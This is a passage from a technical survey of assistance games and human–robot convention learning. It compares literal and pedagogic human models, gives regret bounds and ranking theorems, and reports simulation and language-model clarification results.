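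The best fixed pair is the one that would have done best on the preferences that came up. With α = 1 − 1/e, the paper gives polynomial-time algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Because this is slower than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero, so in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can do this for a larger α unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

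If the players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves from T^(3/4) to √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall then shrinks as T^(−1/2) instead of T^(−1/4), so halving it takes four times as many rounds instead of 16 times as many.

The human has a much harder job than the assistant in this scheme, because the human's algorithm must run the central planner on all the preferences seen so far. This requires knowing every robot action and its value under every preference. The assistant needs to know only its own available actions and the rewards it receives. It runs a separate copy of a standard learning rule for each human action, so one copy learns what to do after a whistle and another after a clap.

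Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adjust the planner so that, with high probability, the number of times the human changes plans grows only about as fast as √T. This gives the assistant time to adapt after each change. With the shared code, the assistant doesn't need to adapt by trial and error, because the human briefly stops playing normally and spells out the assistant's new policy.

As a guide to real collaborations, the guarantees are weak. The bound for players without a code is proportional to

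M_H^(5/4) · M_A^(3/4) · T^(3/4) · log(M_A · T)

plus a smaller term, where M_H and M_A are the numbers of human and assistant actions. If each player has four actions and the unstated constant is 1, the bound is larger than all the reward on offer until the players have passed ten billion rounds. The shared code brings this down to tens of millions. The algorithms may do far better than their bounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, but nothing in the theorems promises that a person and an assistant will settle on a good convention in an afternoon.

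The theorems also require that the preferences do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing those rounds, there are games in which no learning algorithm succeeds. With three preferences and two signals, the adversary can force an expected regret of at least T/6. The guarantee therefore does not cover people whose wants change in response to what the assistant does, even if they are not adversarial.

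### When one round of reasoning is enough

In some games, one convention is obvious. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (July 2026) look for it using a hierarchy of four players. The literal human (H0) is at the bottom, and the literal robot (R1) interprets actions as if they came from H0. The pedagogic human (H2) teaches R1, and the pragmatic robot (R3) interprets actions as if they came from H2.

One example is a building task with blocks, in which the human wants one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain to be placed. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places one block, then the robot places the other. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1, so the total is 2, 0 or −2.

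Suppose the human wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. R1 reasons that an expert building the wide shape would always do this, while an expert building the tall shape would do it half the time. If b is the probability that R1 gave the wide shape beforehand, its new probability is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper bound, because it assumes the human never makes mistakes. When b = 0.2, the bound is one third, so R1 still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, puts its block on top, and completes the wrong shape. The human could start with a block on top instead, but R1 would treat that as proof of the tall shape and add the missing block at the side. The human cannot get the wide shape built whenever b is below 1/3.

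A similar limit on the robot's belief applies whenever an action that suits the true goal also suits another one. If the action is one of k equally good choices under the true goal and one of m under the only other possible goal, a literal robot's belief in the true goal cannot rise above mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), where b is its belief in that goal before seeing the action.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call R1 incorrigible in the short term, meaning that nothing the human does can correct it in time. R3 isn't subject to the ceiling because it expects the human to place the block on top if they want the tall shape and at the side if they want the wide one. A block at the side therefore makes it certain of the wide shape, whatever it believed before. They argue that this makes a pragmatic robot safer even if its model of the human is inaccurate, because it responds more to what people do. In AI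 safety, "corrigible" usually means more broadly that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, and a robot that builds the right shape doesn't necessarily have that property.

The extra responsiveness lets everyone correct the pragmatic robot, R3, but R3 does worse than the literal robot, R1, if people are literal and don't use this ability. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape, as the robot believes. R1 always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. R3 is always right with pedagogic humans. With literal humans, it is right for everyone who wants the wide shape, but half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and R3 builds the wrong shape for all of them. Its success rate is then 20% + 40% = 60%.

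The block game belongs to a class that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. A game is in this class, for a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions:

1. Every goal has its own best actions for H2, and no action is best for two goals.
2. Teaching is free. The best teaching action for each goal is also the first step of a plan that would be optimal if the robot already knew the goal.

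They prove that in such a game, H2 and R3 form an optimal equilibrium if both players are perfectly rational. By condition 1, the human's first action identifies the goal, and from then on the two can act as if the robot had always known it. By condition 2, they have lost nothing compared with a pair that had full information from the start, and no pair of policies can do better than that. The players therefore don't need to go on to H4 or R5.

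The algorithm that checks the conditions and finds the convention runs in time O(|Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|), which is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With four of each, there are 64 combinations. The algorithm takes about as much work as planning with a known goal.

The class of action-separable games is narrow, however, because no two goals can share a best action. A game with more goals than human actions therefore cannot be action-separable, which rules out the six tools with two signals and a kitchen with ten recipes and four actions. Giving the human more signals doesn't always help either. With the red and blue buttons of Fisac and colleagues, H0 has no reason to prefer either button, so R1 learns nothing from a press, and H2 has no reason to prefer one either. The algorithm classifies the game as not separable, although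 any agreed meaning for the buttons would solve it. The hierarchy can only amplify differences that already exist in how people act alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the cases where an action is best for several goals, so that observing it only narrows down which goal the human has.

### The precision demanded of the human

The assumption of perfect rationality matters a great deal in that theorem. In the block game with b = 0.2, suppose a human wants the wide shape and is reasoning about R1. If R1 never makes a mistake, it will complete the tall shape whatever the human does, so the human earns 0 either way and has no reason to choose the side. To break the tie, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make R1 slightly noisy, choosing by the Boltzmann rule with rationality βᴿ. The human should then start at the side in case R1 puts its own block there too by mistake.

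The value of this hope is easy to work out. After a block at the side, R1 gives the wide shape a probability of 1/3, so it values a second block at the side at 2/3 and one on top at 4/3. The gap between them is

κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b) = 2/3

With βᴿ = 10, the chance of a slip is about exp(−10 × 2/3), or 1 in 800. A slip is worth 2 to the human, so starting at the side gives an advantage of about 0.0025, which is less than a tenth of a percent of the game's reward range of −2 to 2. Someone who wants the tall shape has an equally small reason to start on top.

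If the human is also Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10, an advantage of 0.0025 leads them to choose the side 50.6% of the time. R3 accounts for this, so it learns almost nothing from the choice. Its belief in the wide shape rises from 0.200 to 0.204, while even the literal robot's would have risen to one third.

The next table gives the result for different values of βᴿ, still with b = 0.2. The last column shows the minimum rationality R3 must assume in the human for a block at the side to raise its probability for the wide shape above 0.5.

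| Rationality of R1 (βᴿ) | Advantage of starting at the side, for the wide shape | Human rationality (β) needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 545 |

A person with β = 545 would almost never choose the worse of two options that differed by a hundredth of a point. The requirement falls if the human imagines a clumsier robot, because they then have more reason to hope. But if R1 is close to random, its reply hardly depends on what the human does, and a person who wants the tall shape again has little reason to avoid the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac set βᴿ to 1 in their simulations, where R3 passes the ceiling easily. The designer can choose βᴿ for the model inside the robot but cannot control what kind of robot an actual person imagines.

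As with the toolboxes, following the convention is much easier than arriving at it. If the human already knows how R3 interprets each move, starting at the side earns 2 for the wide shape and starting on top earns 0. These rewards are reversed for the tall shape. The right move is now better by 2 rather than 0.0025, so even a fairly careless person will nearly always make it.

### What worst-case hardness means for people

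People teach and interpret each other quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that the problem is intractable. *Intentional communication*, by Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, examines this conflict with a model of a sender and a receiver. The sender must find a sequence of actions that achieves practical goals and also conveys messages, and the receiver must infer the messages from the actions. Both problems are NP-hard, even though the sender only predicts the receiver's inference and the model has no endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

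Their explanation is that people face only some of the cases the model covers. The receiver's problem becomes tractable if the sender has few practical goals and either conveys few messages or conveys them unambiguously. Unambiguous messages alone are not enough, because the receiver still has to consider every combination of practical goals that might have produced the same actions. The sender's problem is harder, and having few practical goals and few messages makes it tractable only if the sequence of actions is also short. Small assistance games like the kitchen meet all these conditions.

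An NP-hardness proof covers a problem's full range of possible cases, and most of the cases people meet may still be easy. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* illustrates this with the travelling salesperson problem of finding a short route through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard in general, but it is almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle and still fairly easy if only a few lie inside it. The hidden-goal games of Fern and colleagues are similar, since they are hard only when the human's actions reveal almost nothing.

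Accepting answers that are only roughly right doesn't always make the computation tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that many intractable problems are also intractable to approximate, and the 63% limit is a result of this kind. Rules of thumb can do very well in the games that suit them, but no quick rule does better than 63% in all games.

The hardness results imply that people do not play the optimal policy in every large assistance game, provided that P and NP differ and that brains cannot quickly solve problems no computer can solve quickly. A robot that assumes people play optimally therefore has a misspecified human model in some of those games, however clever and motivated its users are. Misspecification should be most likely where goals far outnumber signals and no familiar convention applies.

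People may be unable to do a computation even when a fast algorithm exists for it. A computer can solve the block game with a handful of multiplications, but a person reasoning the same way would have to notice a difference of 0.0025. Running time doesn't measure how precise a person must be, what they must remember about what the robot has seen, or what they must know about how the robot learns.

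For any single game, though, someone has to find the convention only once. A designer can run a computer for days to find it, accept a good approximation if the best convention is too hard to compute, and then tell people the result. The person with the toolboxes can whistle for tools 1, 2 and 5 and clap for the rest without knowing anything about maximum coverage.

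## The view that robots should expect people to teach

Fisac and colleagues build their proposal on the fact that people are poor at long calculations but good at working out what someone else knows. They accept that people are not ideally rational, but they expect people to treat a robot much as they treat one another, by attributing beliefs and intentions to it and acting to correct it when it misunderstands. A robot that expects this can learn from a pause or an odd choice of ingredient. The designer's computer does the demanding planning, so the person only has to interact with the robot as they already do with other people.

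The psychological model behind the proposal comes from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. They studied a teacher who picks examples to convey a concept, and a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help. In three experiments, each with a different kind of concept, the model fitted people's choices and inferences well. In its simplest form, it consists of two rules:

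P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The teacher favours examples d that would lead the learner to the right concept h. The learner favours concepts for which the teacher would have picked d. Each rule depends on the other, so a solution is a pair of policies that satisfies both. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) treats such models as the same process of mutual adjustment, stopped after different numbers of steps.

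### The fixed point between a noisy teacher and a pragmatic robot

Fisac and colleagues changed the teacher's aim. The human in their model wants the meal made, and teaches the robot only as far as knowing more makes it more useful. In each round the robot acts first, and the human sees its action before responding. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the reward the pair can expect from the human's action aᴴ and the robot's action aᴿ onwards, when the robot's belief is b and the true goal is θ. They then need four equations.

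The human is Boltzmann-rational:

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

The robot uses that policy to interpret what it sees:

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ)

It picks the action with the highest expected value, averaged over goals and over the human's likely replies:

πᴿ(s, b) = argmax over aᴿ of Σ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

And the value of a pair of actions is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows:

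Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ · E[ Q(s′, b′, a′ᴴ, πᴿ(s′, b′); θ) ]

The equations are circular because Q depends on the robot's next belief b′, which depends on the human's policy, which depends on Q. In the last round, Q is just the immediate reward, so the circularity disappears. A planner can therefore start there and work backwards, looking in each earlier round for values and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

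To see what agreement requires, suppose a person wants either soup or salad and can push a bowl or a plate towards the robot, which then makes one of the two dishes. The right dish earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot starts out 90% sure that the person wants salad.

The obvious convention is that the bowl means soup and the plate means salad. If the robot follows it, the right signal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the person is e^β times as likely to send the right one. At β = 5 that ratio is about 148, and a bowl raises the robot's belief in soup from 10% to 94%. The robot then makes soup, so the convention holds. At β = 1 the ratio is about 2.7, and a bowl raises the belief to only 23%. The robot still makes salad, so the person has no reason to push the bowl, and the convention fails.

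The robot starts to follow the person's signal at β = ln 9, or about 2.2. At that point the person sends the right signal 90% of the time, which is also how often the robot would be right if it always made salad. At higher β, following the signal is more accurate. But the equations have another solution at every β, in which the robot always makes salad and the person pushes either dish at random because the signal changes nothing.

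### Four recipes

To test the idea, Fisac and colleagues simulated a kitchen in which either player could slice and chop, but only the robot could purée tomatoes or toast bread. In a game with four recipes, the robot began with no information about which one the human wanted. The table gives the share of games in which the pair made the right meal.

| Human's rationality | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
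|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Fully rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, both methods do about as well as picking one of the four recipes at random. At higher values of β, the pedagogic pair does much better than the standard method, and at β = 2.5 it matches the standard method with a human who never errs.

The two columns differ in both the human and the robot, though. The standard method pairs a literal human with a literal robot, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the human teaching and how much from the robot expecting it. The soup and salad game, in which the human signals soup by waiting instead of adding spinach, isolates the robot's part. The robot initially believes that the human wants salad. The human acts the same way with a literal and a pragmatic robot, but only the pragmatic robot makes the soup.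 The literal robot assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and a human who believed that and wanted salad might well leave the spinach to the robot.

### Letting the robot's plan answer for the human

Fisac and colleagues had only two recipes, so they could solve their equations by dividing the range of possible beliefs into a grid. Malik and colleagues found a better method for larger games by changing the Bellman update, the step in which a planner computes the value of acting now from the values of the situations that could follow.

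Their planner works with conditional plans for the robot. Such a plan, σ, consists of an action now, aᴿ, and a follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each thing the human might do. The method runs as follows:

1. Start at the last round, and record what each plan is worth in every combination of world state and goal.
2. Move back one round, and build longer plans by attaching a follow-up to every possible human action.
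3. For each plan, state and goal, compute what each human action would be worth if the robot kept to the plan.
4. Assume that the human takes the best of those actions, and record the resulting value of the plan.
5. Discard plans that could never be the best choice, and repeat back to the first round.
6. Choose the plan with the highest average value under the robot's starting belief.

Write s for a world state together with a goal, and α_σ(s) for the value of plan σ there. The calculation in step 3 is then

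Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′), summed over s′

and step 4 sets α_σ(s) to R(s) plus γ times the largest of these values.

This removes the search over decision rules because the human's problem no longer depends on the robot's belief. Once the plan fixes how the robot responds when a person prepares bread, that response is the same whatever the person wants, so someone who wants soup no longer has to consider what someone who wanted a sandwich would have done. The planner can then find the best action for each goal separately.

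In the kitchen with sandwich and soup, one robot plan is to prepare meat now, then bread if the human waited and tomatoes otherwise. A human who wants soup can still get it by preparing tomatoes or bread, but waiting or adding more meat would make soup impossible in two rounds. A human who wants a sandwich has to wait, because the robot would add tomatoes after any ingredient. The planner can work out what each human does from eight values, four for each goal. With ten recipes, it would need 40 values for each plan, while the 2016 reduction would require considering over a million decision rules.

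This is how waiting comes to mean "sandwich" in the solution that Malik and colleagues computed. Waiting serves only as a signal, since someone cooking alone would gain nothing by it.

The method finds an optimal plan if the human is rational. Because it compares plans by their value, it avoids poor fixed points such as the robot that always makes salad for a person who signals reliably. It doesn't determine which of two equally valuable conventions to use, such as whether a bowl means soup or salad.

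To allow for human error, the planner replaces the best action in step 4 with an average:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | Qᴴ) · Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ), summed over aᴴ

Here πᴴ can be any rule that turns action values into probabilities, such as the Boltzmann rule or one that takes the best action most of the time and a random action otherwise.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the new solver took 0.11 seconds, compared with 395 seconds for the standard solver. With six recipes, it still took only 0.31 seconds. Adding ingredients slowed both solvers more than adding recipes did, presumably because each ingredient is one more human action for which every plan needs a follow-up. But the new solver took five seconds to solve a three-ingredient game that the standard solver could not finish in two hours. Approximate solvers improved as well. With six or seven ingredients and a limit of 30,000 simulated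 games, only the modified solver found a good plan.

### How much depends on the human

Malik and colleagues then trained four robots, each with a different assumption about the human, on a game with three ingredients and four recipes. They paired every robot with each of four simulated humans. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal.

| Actual human | Pragmatic robot, expects no errors | Pragmatic robot, expects noise | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects noise |
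|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The success rate, averaged over the four robots, was above 90% with either pedagogic human, about 70% with the literal human who made no errors, and about 40% with the noisy literal human. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching by the human is clearly important. A follow-up with other kinds of human error, including a bias toward waiting, showed the same pattern.

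This is good evidence for having a human who teaches, but weak evidence for having a robot that expects teaching. A literal robot that expected no errors did as well with the pedagogic humans as the pragmatic robots did. Averaged over all four humans, it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 77% for the pragmatic robots. The noisy literal human did best with the robot that expected exactly that human. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The case for the pragmatic robot therefore rests more on games like soup and salad, in which the most informative evidence is something the human didn't do.

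These are all early results on small simulated tasks, and a program played the human in everything except a small pilot study. The human also knows the robot's plan perfectly, since the action values come directly from it.

Later work has extended the idea to richer tasks, usually by loosening it. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained simulated robot arms to teach and learn 35 arrangements of three blocks. Their pedagogic teacher earned a bonus whenever it could recognise its own goal from its own movements. This cut the share of ambiguous demonstrations, in a test built from confusable goals, from 64% to 9%. Their pragmatic learner earned the same kind of bonus. The score was the rate of recognising the teacher's goal multiplied by the rate of reaching goals, here with 100 demonstrations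 of each:

| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive teacher | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Pedagogic teacher | 0.31 | 0.62 |

With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the gap between pairs narrowed, with the worst scoring 0.70 and the best 0.82, so teaching matters most when examples are scarce. But the "pragmatic" learner gained most when its teacher was not teaching. Neither player had a model of the other, so the learner's advantage came from making its own behaviour easier to decode, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether robots should expect to be taught.

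Lazarski and Fernández Fisac kept the reasoning about the other player and showed that one round of it is enough in a narrow class of games. Outside that class, they still think optimal strategies take too much computation to find while the robot is working.

### Noisy choice and limited computation

In Fisac and colleagues' solution, the human errs only when choosing an action, like any Boltzmann-rational human, because the action values (Q) already account for the robot's revised belief, its reply and everything that follows. Fisac and colleagues nevertheless present the solution as a departure from the ideally rational human. Malik and colleagues' more general human also errs only when choosing, because the rule that produces the errors takes correct action values as its input.

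Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, state the general objection that in a Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on its true value, not on how hard that value is to find. They imagine someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. The person goes to the orange star when it is easy to find but settles for the blue one when finding orange takes a harder search, even though the best route to it is no longer than before. A Boltzmann model gives the same prediction in both mazes, so it can fit the switch only with a change in the person's preferences.

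The same distinction matters for teaching. In the example of the bowl and the plate, a person who looks only one action ahead sees no reason to prefer either dish, because neither is a meal, and pushes whichever is nearer. If that is the plate, a robot that assumes a teacher with β = 5 and starts from even odds becomes over 99% sure that the person wants salad. Being more careful doesn't help, because a person who never slips will still push the nearer dish every time.

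Higher stakes don't reduce mistakes by someone who has not worked out what the signal will do, though they do for the Boltzmann teacher. If the right meal were worth 2 instead of 1, the Boltzmann teacher would send the wrong signal about once in 22,000 tries instead of once in 150.

A person who fails to track the robot's belief causes a different problem. In the soup and salad game, the pragmatic robot starts out believing that the human wants salad and takes waiting as a sign that they want soup. Suppose the human does want salad and waits because they think the robot already knows. The robot then abandons its correct belief and makes soup. This human may be willing to teach but doesn't realise that there is anything left to teach.

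Researchers can build such limits into a model in several ways. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models an agent that plans how to reach its goal, acts on the plan, and revises it along the way. An observer can then attribute a bad move to a short-sighted plan instead of a different goal. People seem to reason about others this way. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), participants watched an agent hunt for gems behind locked doors, sometimes shutting itself off from the gem it wanted. A model that included planning mistakes matched participants' guesses about the agent's goal best overall (a correlation of 0.87), although models with only random slips did slightly better when the mistakes were slips.

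Jacob and colleagues instead infer how long each person thinks before acting. They simulated five maze-solvers who searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead. Their method recovered the depths almost exactly and predicted 44% of moves, while a Boltzmann model predicted 20% and gave all five about the same β. The test favoured their method because the simulated agents had the kind of limit it was designed to infer.

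On records of real people, the model with a thinking budget lost nearly all of its advantage in prediction. In a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three, both models identified the intended colour about 84% of the time when fitted by skill. In chess, the model with a thinking budget scored 44.2%, and its rival, which adjusted how the search balanced new moves against promising ones, scored 43.8%. The fitted budgets were more informative, because in the colour game they distinguished the weakest pairs, who looked like purely literal speakers, from stronger pairs, who mixed literal speech with reasoning about the listener. A model that treats errors as noise can therefore predict people's choices fairly well without showing why they err, which a robot needs to know to infer what someone wants.

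### Can noise stand in for a wrong estimate?

Fisac and colleagues reply that the noise also represents people's errors in estimating the robot's belief. If people sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, their actions will scatter around the right one, and a Boltzmann model may describe them adequately.

A rough estimate of the robot's initial beliefs is also often good enough. In the bowl and plate game with β = 5, the robot responds to a bowl with soup as long as its initial belief in soup is above 0.7%, so the person doesn't need to know whether that belief is 10% or 40%. A robot that pays close attention to the person's choices makes the person's calculation easier, which is probably the best argument that ordinary social skill will suffice.

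The reply works less well when the errors are all in the same direction. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) told 20 people that a machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on top of it, and asked them to choose examples for someone who didn't know the rule. The teachers rated their confidence at 6 out of 7 on average, but only half of the 200 learners who saw the examples could predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake.

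The teachers chose good examples for a learner who considered fewer rules than the real learners did. For 15 of the teachers, the examples would have made an ideal learner almost certain of the right rule if that learner considered only 30 simple rules. With 120 possible rules, the number fell to five. Real learners also considered stranger rules, such as one requiring the blocks to spell an English word.

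Random noise is a poor model of that mistake, because it makes every teacher's examples less reliable without making any wrong idea more likely to go unaddressed. A robot that assumed a noisy but well-informed teacher would take the missing examples as evidence, because such a teacher would probably have ruled out the spelling rule if they had wanted to. Designers have an advantage over human learners because they can choose which goals the robot considers and tell the user what they are. Aboody and colleagues found that learners did better with the same examples after seeing similar machines that narrowed down the possible rules.

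Shafto and colleagues defend their model differently, as an account of the problem that teachers and learners are solving. Such an account can explain much of what people do even if they only approximate the solution. This is a reasonable defence of a psychological theory, but a robot that uses the model's probabilities to decide what someone wants will draw the wrong conclusion when the person's approximation is poor.

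A designer could try to model the faulty estimate directly, by treating what the person thinks the robot believes as a hidden quantity alongside θ. The robot would then have to form beliefs about the person's beliefs about its own beliefs, which is the hierarchy that the 2016 reduction and the fixed point were meant to avoid.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, instead dropped the equilibrium, arguing that it is intractable in general and may require too much strategic reasoning from people. In their model, neither player reasons about what the other believes. The human makes a single joint plan for both players, assumes that the robot will do its part, and sometimes announces part of the plan, as in "Can you pass me the red key?" The robot looks for goals and plans that would explain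 both the human's words and actions, using a limited search to estimate the value of each step.

This system, called CLIPS, still infers what an instruction leaves out. If there are three red keys, it works out which one the person needs from where the person is heading. On 30 puzzles with locked doors, 97% of the help it chose was correct, against 58% and 65% for two versions of a robot that took the instruction literally. In a simulated household, the literal robot's plans were about one and a half times as long as CLIPS's. CLIPS also agreed closely with 100 people who judged what the person in each puzzle wanted and how the robot should help. The researchers wrote the instructions, so these judgments show how people interpret such requests, but not how they would act if they had to make themselves clear to a robot.

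## The view that robots should read people literally

Suppose a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. Milli and Dragan use this example to compare the two ways a robot can be wrong about the person it is watching. If the grass is allowed, a literal human picks grass or pavement at random, while a pedagogic human always picks the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

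A human on the grass settles the question for any robot. The two interpretations differ when the human takes the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot computes

P(allowed | pavement) = (½ · ½) / (½ · ½ + ½ · 1) = 1/3

A pragmatic robot puts the probability that the grass is allowed at zero, because a teacher would have used it if it were. If the human is literal, zero is too low, since a third of the literal people who take the pavement are free to use the grass. If the human is a teacher, zero is correct and the literal robot's estimate of 1/3 is too high.

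Both robots would still guess "forbidden", so the difference matters only if the robot can do something about its doubt. Suppose that crossing the grass earns the robot 6 if it is allowed and −6 if it is forbidden, that keeping to the pavement earns 0, and that the robot can pay 1 to look up the park's rules first. After seeing the human on the pavement, the literal robot expects to gain 1/3 · 5 − 2/3 · 1 = 1 from looking up the rules, so it does. The pragmatic robot has no doubt to resolve and stays on the pavement. Average rewards, leaving out the human's own walk, are:

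| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Literal human | 1.50 | 2.25 |

The literal robot mistakenly spends effort getting information that a teacher has already given it. The pragmatic robot can make a different mistake, which is to avoid the grass because a literal human happened not to use it.

### The ranking theorem

Milli and Dragan proved that these four pairs come in the same order, apart from ties, in any game where the players share a payoff. They call the literal human H0, the literal robot R0, the pedagogic human H1 and the pragmatic robot R1. (In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's numbering, R1 is the literal robot.) The payoff U(H, R) can be the pair's reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The proof uses best responses, now measured by U, and improving responses, which meet a weaker condition. An improving response to R0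 is a human policy IR(R0) that does at least as well with R0 as the literal human does: U(IR(R0), R0) ≥ U(H0, R0).

The literal robot is a best response to the literal human, the pedagogic human is an improving response to the literal robot, and the pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human. The theorem is then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

and each inequality takes one step to prove:

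1. R1 is a best response to H1, so no other robot does better with H1, and R0 is another robot.
2. H1 is an improving response to R0, so H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does.
3. R0 is a best response to H0, so R1 cannot do better with H0.

The same argument applies one level up, to a human who teaches the pragmatic robot and a robot that expects to be taught this way, and to any other pair of neighbouring levels.

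The theorem gives a cautious designer a reason to choose the literal robot. With either human, the literal robot earns at least U(H0, R0). The pragmatic robot might earn only U(H0, R1), which is never higher than U(H0, R0) and can be much lower. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) suggests a similar strategy for other kinds of error. Models of humans will probably always be somewhat wrong, but some errors do less damage than others, so a designer may be able to limit the harm by consistently erring in the safer direction.

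### What the proof requires

The proof requires only that teaching does not make things worse than ignoring the robot would, so the teacher doesn't have to choose the best demonstration, or even a good one. Suppose the teacher in the park forgets about the robot one time in ten and takes the pavement when the grass is allowed. A pragmatic robot that expects this still earns more with the teacher than the literal robot does, 2.70 compared with 2.45.

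The theorem requires much more of the robots, which must respond perfectly to the humans they expect. It therefore covers a robot that is wrong about whether people teach but right about everything else. A literal robot's human model can also be wrong in other ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid with two rewards, who heads for the nearer one because they cannot see the other. A robot that expects ordinary Boltzmann noise concludes that the nearer reward must be nearly as good as the other, or better. In the paper's simulations, the harm from using the wrong human model was much greater than the differences in how well the robot could learn from different kinds of irrational people.

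The theorem's order for the two mismatched pairs can reverse when the robots are not best responses. In simulations by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a naive teacher with a pragmatic learner did better than a pedagogic teacher with a literal learner. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the pragmatic learner also did better than the literal learner when both had the naive teacher, so the literal learner was not the best response to that teacher.

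The theorem also has less to do with pragmatic reasoning than the names suggest. The claim that one mismatch is worse than the other, U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), follows from the second and third steps alone, and neither step uses any property of R1. It would hold even if R1 acted at random, because it requires only that a literal human does best with a literal robot and that an improving human does at least as well with that robot.

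A designer chooses the robot and usually has to take people as they come, so the more useful comparison is between two robots facing the same mixture of people. If a share p of people teach, the pragmatic robot does better on average when

p · [U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)] > (1 − p) · [U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)]

The theorem guarantees that neither bracket is negative, but it doesn't determine which is larger. In the park they are 0.50 and 0.75, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than 60% of people teach. With other rewards, the threshold could be close to 0% or 100%.

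The second step can also fail, because some people do worse when they try to teach. Suppose someone wants to show the robot that the grass is forbidden, so they step onto it and jump straight off. A literal robot that expects no mistakes sees a person on the grass and concludes that it is allowed. If this teacher also walks on the grass when it is allowed, the robot always crosses it, and the average reward is 0. A literal human earns 1.50 with the pragmatic robot, so the mismatch between a teacher and a literal robot is now the worse of the two. Milli and Dragan's definition excludes such teachers by assumption.

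### Telling the two kinds of people apart

A robot that worked with the same person for long enough might not have to guess. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models can learn which kind of speaker is instructing them. Two simulated speakers gave instructions for building with coloured blocks, and 12 of each speaker's 20 instructions left out a colour or a number. The missing detail always matched the previous structure when the speaker was Pragmatic Pia, but it did not match in eight of the 12 cases when the speaker was Literal Lisa.

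A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a clarifying question cost 5. The best policy is therefore never to question Pia, since following the context earns 10 and asking first earns 5. With Lisa, following the context loses 3.3 points on average, and asking still earns 5. None of the three models, all from 2025, came close to this policy:

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
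|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89% |

In a separate test, all three models reported less confidence in their structures when Lisa left something out, though Claude's confidence barely fell. This difference between the speakers did not affect whether the models asked questions. People did better. Those who asked any questions did so in 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though nobody answered them. The models also filled in missing details from context without being told to, so a designer who wants a literal assistant cannot assume that a language model will be one by default.

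### Predicting people and inferring their goals

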